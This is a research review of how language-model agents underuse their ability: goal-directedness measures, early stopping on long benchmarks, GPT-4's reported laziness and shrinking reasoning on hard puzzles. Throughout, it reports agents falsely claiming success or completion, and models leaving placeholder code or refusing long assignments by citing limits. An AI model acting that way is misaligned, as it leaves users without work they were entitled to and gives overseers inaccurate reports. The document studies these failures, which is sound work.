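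This error could be large in the measuring job. In a sample run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after five readings, although it could have taken any number. For a block 7.5 cm high, the average of five readings is typically off by about 0.34 cm, and the average of 100 by less than 0.08 cm. The full-use return therefore reflects how precisely a model measured when that was its only job, which may be much less precisely than it could have.

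Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption with their results. They argue that if the parts took as much motivation as the whole, either the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or conversation length would have explained the drop, and neither happened. This is good evidence that models put more effort into the parts than into the whole, but it doesn't show that they put full effort into the parts.

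Models may also have other goals from their training, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly. Everitt and colleagues accept that such goals could conflict with precise block-stacking, and compare them to the way people and animals save energy. They still think it is useful to know how strongly a model pursues its assigned goal. The score can't show whether a model is saving effort because its developer trained it to be brief or neglecting the task for some other reason.

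The experimenters also left out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger models, but the scores therefore provide little information about agents that keep working without making progress.

A model can also fail while fully pursuing its goal if it has a wrong picture of the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze-like grid towards a goal square. They trained a small program, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Someone who looked only at the model's behaviour might have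 attributed those moves to weak pursuit of the goal.

The 58% is a rough figure. The probe identified only about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly, and with just four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the reconstructed grid by chance. Altering the activity that the probe read from a single layer also did not change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this grid to choose them. The result is still a reason to check what a model believes before concluding that it isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each model's performance on the whole task with its performance on the parts, where many of the same misunderstandings would show up.

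### Goal-directedness as predictability

An earlier definition of goal-directedness does not account for ability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

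Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The observer imagines a mouse that wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and adjusts the rate of mistakes to fit the real mouse as well as possible. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, its score is

p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) + ln 2

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always finds it scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

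The two definitions give different results when ability differs. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell and finds the cheese in 80% of trials when it tries as hard as it can. Another could find it every time but wanders off in 20% of trials. An observer who records only where the cheese was and where each mouse went would give both a predictability score of 0.19.

To apply the formula of Everitt and colleagues, we can score finding the cheese as 1 and missing it as −1. The random return is then 0, and both mice average 0.6. The first mouse's full-use return is also 0.6, so its goal-directedness is 1. The second mouse's full-use return is 1, which makes its goal-directedness 0.6, and only this formula shows that it could have done better.

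Predictability scores also depend on the difficulty of the task. MacDermott and colleagues tested theirs on simple programs crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The scores fell as they made the programs' moves more random. They also enlarged the target area from one square to four, using a program that played perfectly at each size. The score for pursuing the stated target fell as the target became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. A lower score on one task than on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean less effort.

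With the earlier definition, the experimenter doesn't have to divide a task into parts or know the goal in advance. They can search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. But the result depends on which outcomes they consider. MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, since any system with fixed responses can look perfectly directed towards its own actions.

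### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the four block tasks on models from late 2025 or 2026. There are no scores for reasoning models either. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but those models often made up the software's replies instead of waiting for them.

A repeat would probably need harder tasks, because two models were already close to the maximum in early 2025. Problems with at most five blocks are also small by current standards. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for standard block-stacking problems with more than 100 goal blocks, though that experiment did not measure how much of its ability the model used.

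In the closest newer parallel, *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions one at a time and then several in a single prompt. One of their question sets was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The last column below applies the goal-directedness formula to their results, with the score on single questions as the full-use return. The models labelled R1 are small models trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

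| Model | One at a time | In sets of six | Formula score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | 0.73 |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | 48.1% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 53.4% | 0.84 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −0.06 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 47.7% | 32.1% | 0.31 |

The more capable models generally kept more of their ability, unlike in the block tasks. But the comparison is loose, because answering six unrelated questions takes less planning than measuring blocks to build with them. The models' developers also trained them differently, and the two weakest models are both from the R1 group.

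The models did put less work into each question when given more questions at once. Li and colleagues found that the open models' reasoning per question typically shrank to about 29% of its usual length in sets of ten. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available space, so the models were not running out of room. Results suffered most on questions that needed long reasoning, while easy questions could be answered just as well with much less. A strong model may therefore score well in the table partly because it finds more of the questions easy.

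Claude Opus 5 reduced its output by only 18% in sets of six questions, compared with 36% to 80% for the other models. But it still lost accuracy on questions clearly within its ability. Li and colleagues selected questions it had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, and its accuracy on them fell by about 7 percentage points in sets of ten.

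## Stopping before the work is done on long tasks

An agent can fall short of its ability on an hours-long task by stopping with budget left or by running out of time. Either one can leave the same half-finished files.

### How an agent comes to stop too early

An agent deciding whether to stop has to compare its work with what the task requires, usually without outside help. It may mistake partial work for finished work and wrongly declare the task complete. Or it may know that more could be done but expect no further gain, and so admit failure or submit a mediocre result.

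Sometimes a model treats the end of a stage as the end of the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was assigned a multi-stage research project. It wrote a hypothesis and a way to refute it, then stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds with the words "Ready for your next instruction." Pausing like this would make sense in a conversation, but nobody was going to reply during this run. The model had run no experiments and scored zero.

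An agent can also rely on the wrong signs of success. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent worked in business software that returned an error for a misspelled field but not for a poor business decision. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal or wrong. The paper suggests that training on code encourages this, because code that runs and passes its tests usually counts as finished.

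Overconfidence makes further checking look unnecessary. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had models estimate the chance that a coding agent would succeed. The true success rates were 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, and all three models overestimated them. In one example, the estimate rose from 72% before the agent had written any code to 78% partway through. But overconfidence can also prolong a run. In *ResearchGym* (2026), overconfident agents kept tuning methods that didn't work. One wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline was 3,395.

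*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) measured premature stopping directly by starting agents on work that was incomplete but could still be finished. Under an ordinary stopping rule, 40 of 66 runs ended too early. When the software required evidence of completion before letting an agent stop, none did. In a small subset with unfamiliar faults, the stricter rule cut early stops from 6 of 18 to none, but supported completions rose only from 30 to 31 of 36 runs.

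More capable models may be better at recognising failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and wrongly claimed success in 3 of the 20 failures. The other two models made false claims in 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failures. The samples are small, but these figures count false claims only among failures. The share of completion claims that are true is harder to interpret because it also depends on how often the model succeeds. In the patient-advocacy cases, Vasudevan and colleagues found that 88% of Claude Opus 5's clear claims of completion were true, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 82% of its runs and Haiku 4.5 in 14%, so those are the shares that would have been true if each model had claimed completion every time.

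A model that expects no further gain from continuing may be correct. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during their runs whether the task was still feasible, and tested a rule that ended the run as soon as a model answered no. The rule cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Improving a program for hours

Optimisation tasks have no obvious end, so the agent has to decide when further improvement is no longer worth pursuing. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, built 36 of them. Each starts with a program that works but performs badly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen tasks involve ordinary software such as sorting and encryption, four involve code for graphics chips, seven involve training or running AI models, and ten are puzzles. Agents can measure their progress as they work, and a hidden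 test scores the final version. On tasks about speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time / final time) / log(starting time / reference time)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The reference is a solution by a human expert. In one task, the program starts at 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, so matching the reference earns 0.5 and reaching 18 milliseconds earns about 0.93. Each halving of the running time is worth the same 0.17.

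Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on every task in the same harness, Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 0.46. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 and xAI's Grok 4.20 averaged 0.35. All five models now have successors.

Xu and colleagues report that the best predictor of success was persistence, meaning repeatedly measuring, editing and using the results. They say the final score correlated more strongly with persistence than with the quality of the first attempt. Their plots show that models with more steps and longer running times generally scored higher. But they don't give a coefficient for either correlation, so readers can't tell how large the difference is. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fits their conclusion poorly, since it came second overall with a median of only 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6.

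In its best run, for example, Opus 4.6 brought the 750-millisecond program down to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of revision in about 40 minutes. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and quit, although the task allowed two hours. Its best score was still 0.44, nearly half of Opus 4.6's 0.94. A model can therefore get a large share of the score on its first pass and much of the rest by persisting.

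A low step count doesn't always mean that a model quit, because it may have run out of time. On one puzzle, Kimi K2.6 timed out in all three runs after just 2 to 11 steps because it spent so long thinking between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted work to the terminal fewer than ten times before timing out in 9 of its 12 runs on graphics-chip tasks.

Xu and colleagues also read all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the runs by the 11 models in their main comparison. They sorted the failures into four groups:

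- The agent ran out of time or room in its context, the text it can take in at once.
- The agent submitted work that earned nothing, which they call a "capability gap".
- The agent broke a rule of the task, for example by using a forbidden function.
- Something else failed, such as a server.

Timeouts were the main problem for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Tencent's Hunyuan 3 preview. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 more often submitted after little exploration. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke rules in five runs and GLM-5 in four. Half of all violations came from a single task.

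We can't tell from this breakdown how often agents gave up on work they could have done. The "capability gap" group includes both agents that gave up early without improving the program and agents that tried and failed. An agent that made one small improvement and then quit would have scored above zero, so its run wouldn't be among the 302.

### Older and smaller models in the same family

The 17 models include older or smaller versions from several families, which makes comparisons between developers less of a problem. The scores are averages over all 36 tasks.

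| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and the newer K2.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MiMo V2 Pro and the newer V2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax M2.5 and the newer M2.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus and the newer 3.6 Plus | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| MiMo V2.5 and the larger V2.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Newer and larger models usually scored higher, but the table has no iteration counts, so it doesn't measure persistence. The exceptions may have little to do with quitting. Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than its predecessor, and it was among the models that often used up the whole budget without submitting. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored zero on the graphics-chip tasks, where its long thinking used up the time, while the smaller V4 Flash averaged 0.24. On the other 32 tasks, V4 Pro scored slightly higher, at about 0.43 compared with 0.39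 for V4 Flash.

### Working against a 90-minute limit

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), most agents that failed ran out of time. The benchmark's 46 tasks include repairing software, reproducing experiments and playing long games, and agents normally have 90 minutes for each. Agents get partial credit for intermediate goals and pass a task if they earn at least 95% of the maximum score. Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, passing 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%.

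Li and colleagues classified 660 of the 732 runs that fell short. Of these, 79% ended in a timeout, 19% in a voluntary exit, and the rest because of faults in the harness. Timeouts were the most common ending for every model. Runs that timed out were far from complete on average, with mean credit between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

The 124 voluntary exits happened at very different stages of the work. Kimi K2.6 had earned an average credit of 0.11 when it quit, compared with 0.42 for MiniMax M3, 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, and between 0.22 and 0.39 for the other models. In 14 cases, which Li and colleagues call "false finishes", the agent quit with credit of at least 0.75. Half of these came from a single legal task, where seven different models stopped with credit between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because they stopped at nearly the same point, they most likely all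 missed the same requirement, and a model more willing to work might have missed it too.

The benchmark is also useful for comparing models within a family, because it records steps as well as results. A step here is one turn of the loop between model and terminal.

| Older and newer model | Steps per task | Tasks passed out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 | 331 → 197 | 0 → 13 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 302 → 208 | 1 → 7 |
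| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2.7 Code | 188 → 183 | 0 → 3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus and Qwen3.7 Max | 194 → 218 | 1 → 2 |
| GLM 5.1 and GLM 5.2 | 120 → 195 | 2 → 1 |

The two largest improvements came with far fewer steps. Across all 17 models, the correlation between steps per task and pass rate is about −0.2, so there is no sign that models that took more steps did better. Because a time limit stopped most runs, the number of steps depends heavily on how quickly a model works, so this isn't evidence against persistence.

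GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the two models that Xu and colleagues describe as quitting early, averaged more than 300 steps per task here in the same harness. GPT-5.4 worked for an average of 79 minutes out of 90, and Grok 4.20 for 70. Because Grok 4.20 passed no tasks, its 70-minute average suggests that it still ended a fair number of runs early, but neither model habitually quit after a few steps. They may have stopped early in *AutoLab* because the programs they started with already worked, while the tasks here often begin with something broken that the agent can see it has to fix.

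### Free and fixed numbers of steps

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, now more than a year old, with both free and fixed numbers of steps. The agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In Mystery Grid, they moved around a grid to work out what five letters did. In Sequence Exploration, they entered strings of letters and inferred five transformations from the outputs. In Alien Genetics Laboratory, they bred imaginary organisms to learn how traits passed from parents to offspring.

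In the fixed setting, an agent had to perform 50 experiments, or 25 in the genetics task, before it could submit an answer, while in the free setting it could submit at any time. The table shows the average number of tool calls in the fixed setting, then in the free setting. The calls include taking notes and running calculations, which didn't count as experiments.

| Model | Mystery Grid | Sequence Exploration | Alien Genetics |
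|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 → 110 | 93 → 22 | 71 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 → 72 | 85 → 23 | 69 → 33 |
| GLM-4.5 | 88 → 91 | 54 → 18 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 85 → 63 | 67 → 18 | 54 → 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89 → 138 | 99 → 25 | 66 → 17 |

The missing entry is for GLM-4.5. Its published figure for the fixed genetics task is the same as its figure for the grid, which looks like a copying error.

When they could choose, all five models made 67% to 76% fewer tool calls on Sequence Exploration, but three of them did more work on Mystery Grid. Persistence in this experiment therefore depended on the task as well as the model.

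Stopping early had mixed effects on scores. Qwen3-235B lost 6.44 points on Sequence Exploration, which suggests it should have continued. DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls on the genetics task by 83% and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on both the grid and genetics tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit had been too tight for Gemini, but it made fewer tool calls without the limit, so this explanation doesn't fit well. Gemini may have done better because it could stop when it had an answer instead of running experiments it no longer needed.

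More steps can't help much when a task is too hard for the model. Luo and colleagues varied the maximum number of experiments GLM-4.5 could perform, with 32 runs at each limit. On Mystery Grid, its score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with a limit of 125 experiments and fell to 6.56 with 150. On the genetics task, it did best with a limit of 25. Longer runs filled the model's context with old results, and the model did better when the harness cleared those results and had it reread its notes.

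### What happens as tasks grow

Newer models still stop early when given more work. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 1,050 business tasks, from maintaining equipment to planning deliveries, and made some tasks longer by adding connected pieces of work. A scripted solution reads and writes up to about 64,000 tokens for the shortest tasks and up to about a million for the longest.

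On average, agents completed 90.4% of the individual goals in the shortest tasks and 46.8% in the longest. Liu and colleagues also examined failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its tool calls available.

The results by model show that ability on short tasks doesn't predict this well.

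| Model | Goals completed, shortest tasks | Goals completed, longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash trailed Grok 4.6 by 3 percentage points on the shortest tasks and by 52 on the longest. In equipment maintenance, its score fell from 98.6% to 4.6%. The model could evidently do this kind of work, but long tasks also require an agent to keep track of earlier results and coordinate shared resources, so quitting may not be the only cause of the drop.

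In Vasudevan and colleagues' patient-advocacy cases, the weakest model was among the least likely to stop early. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, averaged 127 steps and hit the limit of 150 actions in 54% of its runs, but it reached every required outcome in only 8%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 71 steps and reached every required outcome in 82% of its runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit.

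### Does persistence cause success?

The link between steps and scores in *AutoLab* could mean that persistence leads to better results. It could also mean that stronger models find more changes worth trying. Suppose two agents follow the same rule and stop after two failed changes in a row. Each change by the stronger agent has an 80% chance of improving the program, while for the weaker agent the chance is 40%. If q is the chance that a change fails, the expected number of changes before the agent stops is

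(1 + q) / q²

This gives 30 changes for the stronger agent and 4.4 for the weaker one, so the stronger agent works almost seven times as long even though both tolerate the same number of failures. The gap would be smaller in practice because improvements get harder to find.

Xu and colleagues could help separate the two explanations by counting how many changes in a row failed before each agent stopped, since they have trajectories in which agents measured their programs as they worked. If the count were similar for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 would have run longer because it had more good ideas. If Opus 4.6 kept going through more consecutive failures, it would be more persistent in the sense that matters here.

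Scoring the first attempt separately would help too. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared models that could repair their mistakes. Between two generations, the first-try pass rate on one part of the work, building a software container, rose from 19% to 75%, but the final scores were less than a point apart. The newer model had fewer mistakes to repair, so a count of iterations could make it look less persistent. In robotics, *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) scores the first attempt separately, then records the results of up to 17 rounds of revision. In some tests, it also clears the agent's saved code and notes to see whether earlier attempts helped.

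A similar check would compare the number of steps each agent takes with the minimum the task requires. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding and buying headphones online, which takes at least eight actions. An agent that takes 50 has probably repeated a failing step, so its long run is weak evidence of how it would handle a task that requires 50.

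To remove differences in overall ability, Liu and colleagues compared runs by the same model, in the same business setting and at the same task length. Runs that lasted long enough for the harness to compress the history averaged 1,159 tool calls and completed 71.3% of their goals, while shorter runs averaged 303 calls and completed 37.0%. But part of this difference could arise because runs that were going well continued for longer.

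Stronger evidence comes from changing how long agents work. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of their tasks in a second harness, with instructions not to submit at the first success and to keep improving the program. MiMo V2.5 scored 0.20 higher than in the original harness, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.13 higher. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 in the second harness and 0.21 in a third, simpler one, where its runs cost a fifth as much. For these models, more work probably led to better results, although the harnesses also differed in other ways.

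GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower with the same instructions to keep going. If it did poorly in *AutoLab* mainly because it quit early, the instructions should have helped, unless it didn't follow them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that does well on its first pass has less to gain from trial and error. That would explain why the instructions didn't help, but it fits badly with their claim that GPT-5.4 ranked low because it stopped too soon. Restarting its runs where it stopped would show how much it had left to gain.

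## Short answers and reduced reasoning on hard problems

A model can also fall short within a single answer, by leaving out part of what the user asked for or by ending its reasoning too early. Even with no tools to fail or files to damage, it can still be hard to tell whether the model gave up or got stuck.

### Complaints that GPT-4 was lazy

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become lazy. It gave shorter answers, refused some tasks and wrote placeholder comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. According to CIO Dive, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found that GPT-4 could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work themselves.

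OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a later post, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, it said that only some prompts might give worse results and that people could take a long time to notice. It also said that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and in how often they refuse. Users could therefore have been right about the laziness even without a model update since November.

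*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a test of the problem built by the developer of Aider, a tool for editing code with language models. A model had to move a function out of a class in each of 89 large Python files. A script checked that the moved function was about as long as the original, so a model that replaced the code with a comment would fail.

With Aider's usual editing format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left placeholder comments in 12 of them. When it had to write edits as a "unified diff", a standard format that other programs read, it passed 61% and left placeholders in 4. Emotional appeals, such as telling the model that the user had no hands and would tip $2,000, lowered its scores.

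The new format didn't make the model more capable, so the model could evidently have written some of the code it had left out. But the reduction in laziness probably explains only a small part of the improvement. The model passed about 36 more tasks but left placeholders in only 8 fewer, so many of the earlier failures must have had other causes, such as edits that didn't apply correctly. The older June 2023 GPT-4 also improved, from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too long for it to read.

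One popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Lynch, a software developer, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The December answers were 5% shorter on average, and the difference was highly statistically significant. But Science Times (2023) reported that Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240, which should usually be enough to detect an effect of that size. Even if the effect was real, a 5% difference is too small to explain why GPT-4 left out whole functions.

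In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version intended to reduce "laziness", but its announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), did not explain the cause. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). A user of the coding tool Cursor disagreed, citing a new result from Aider's benchmark in the forum post *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*.

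### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models think less about a puzzle once it becomes hard enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
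- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty space. This takes at least (n+1)^2 − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges n blocks into a target stack.

The models had to list every move and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked them with a simulator, counting any answer with an illegal move as a failure.

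Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which differed by type of puzzle. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but near that size they began to use fewer, even though they mostly had plenty of their token budget left. This drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also occurred in DeepSeek-R1. All three models came out in early 2025.

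A model that reasons less about a harder puzzle may be giving up, or it may have settled on a wrong answer. Shojaee and colleagues looked for complete solutions within Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it found the correct solution later. On the hardest, it found none and often stuck with an early wrong attempt.

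Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models step-by-step algorithms for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

### The objection about long answers

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models understood the puzzles but chose not to write out such long answers. In another user's replication, a model described the pattern of moves and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". The scoring counted such an answer as a failure to reason.

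Lawsen estimated that each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write. The list of moves alone then requires the following numbers of tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Listing every move for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle leaves a model about 23,000 tokens of its 64,000-token limit for reasoning. The list for 13 disks doesn't fit within that limit.

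Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and the models used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry out its steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs are probably in the training data.

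Lawsen also found that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, so a model that correctly said so would still have been scored as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these puzzles, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

The objection explains why no model could list the moves for the largest towers, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up only 2% to 4% of the token limit. Most models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. A model that was only shortening its output would have made correct moves until it stopped, but with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

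Accuracy can also collapse without any drop in effort, because a longer list of moves gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results well. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first errors with eight disks typically came around move 50, its error rate would be more than 1% per move. At that rate, it would solve five disks at most about two-thirds of the time, but it was nearly perfect. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. So it made more errors per move on some larger puzzles, perhaps because it reasoned less about each move.

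Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write and stopped too soon. If so, they were giving up on work they could have done. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write texts of a requested length, also found that some models refused very long assignments, often citing excessive length or platform limits, while others delivered only a summary or outline.

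### Later tests of the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers weren't the only problem. As the number of disks increased, the number of tokens per request rose and then fell.

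Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the model recognised the task was too hard for it. But runs that failed early included only the first few requests, which may have needed less reasoning. When two copies of the model worked together, they began to struggle with just four disks but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

In solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, and it also used the most tokens on these puzzles. So it didn't always reduce its reasoning when it was likely to fail.

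Newer models can handle larger problems. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on simple logical and counting problems at every reasoning setting, and its reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the size of the problem. In the Blocks World tests of *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also grew steadily with the complexity of the plan. But both models were still succeeding at these sizes, so we can't tell whether they would have reasoned less once their accuracy collapsed.

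*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still fell abruptly beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The clearest evidence that models reason less near that difficulty still comes from the 2025 models.

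### Longer reasoning on problems that models fail

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) used public data to compare people and open reasoning models on the same problems, and found that the models usually reasoned for longer when they failed. If models generally gave up on problems they couldn't solve, their failed attempts would tend to be short.

The main dataset contains 400 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. People made 4,091 attempts. Wang measured their effort in seconds and the models' effort in reasoning tokens, then calculated an effect size separately for people and for each model:

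d = (mean log duration when wrong − mean log duration when right) / standard deviation

A positive d means that failed attempts took longer than successful ones. For people, d was −0.10. It was positive for all five models with enough data to calculate it, and ranged from 1.47 to 3.13 for the four with the most data. Averaged on the log scale, the models' failed attempts were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, while people's failed attempts were about 8% shorter than their successful ones.

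Much of this difference arises because harder puzzles take longer and produce more failures. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the models' figure comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle and doesn't show how one model's successful and failed attempts differ.

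On a second dataset, of short stories that require physical or social intuition, the effect sizes were 0.59 to 1.42 for six models and 0.07 for people. A third dataset, on logical relations, gave mixed results. The models again wrote more when they were wrong, but each made only five to eight errors. When Wang analysed the models separately and accounted for each problem's difficulty, successful attempts were longer.

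Some people who failed the visual puzzles seem to have quit early, while others kept working. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

Long failed attempts aren't necessarily evidence of determination either, because a model can stop early when it succeeds. For example, a model willing to try up to ten answers on every puzzle will usually try all ten only when it fails.

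Extra reasoning can also express uncertainty without resolving it. Compared with successful attempts of the same length, failed attempts at the visual puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "actually", and failed attempts at the logic problems contained more repeated phrases. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer, because each extra step could add an error. More capable models did best with shorter reasoning.

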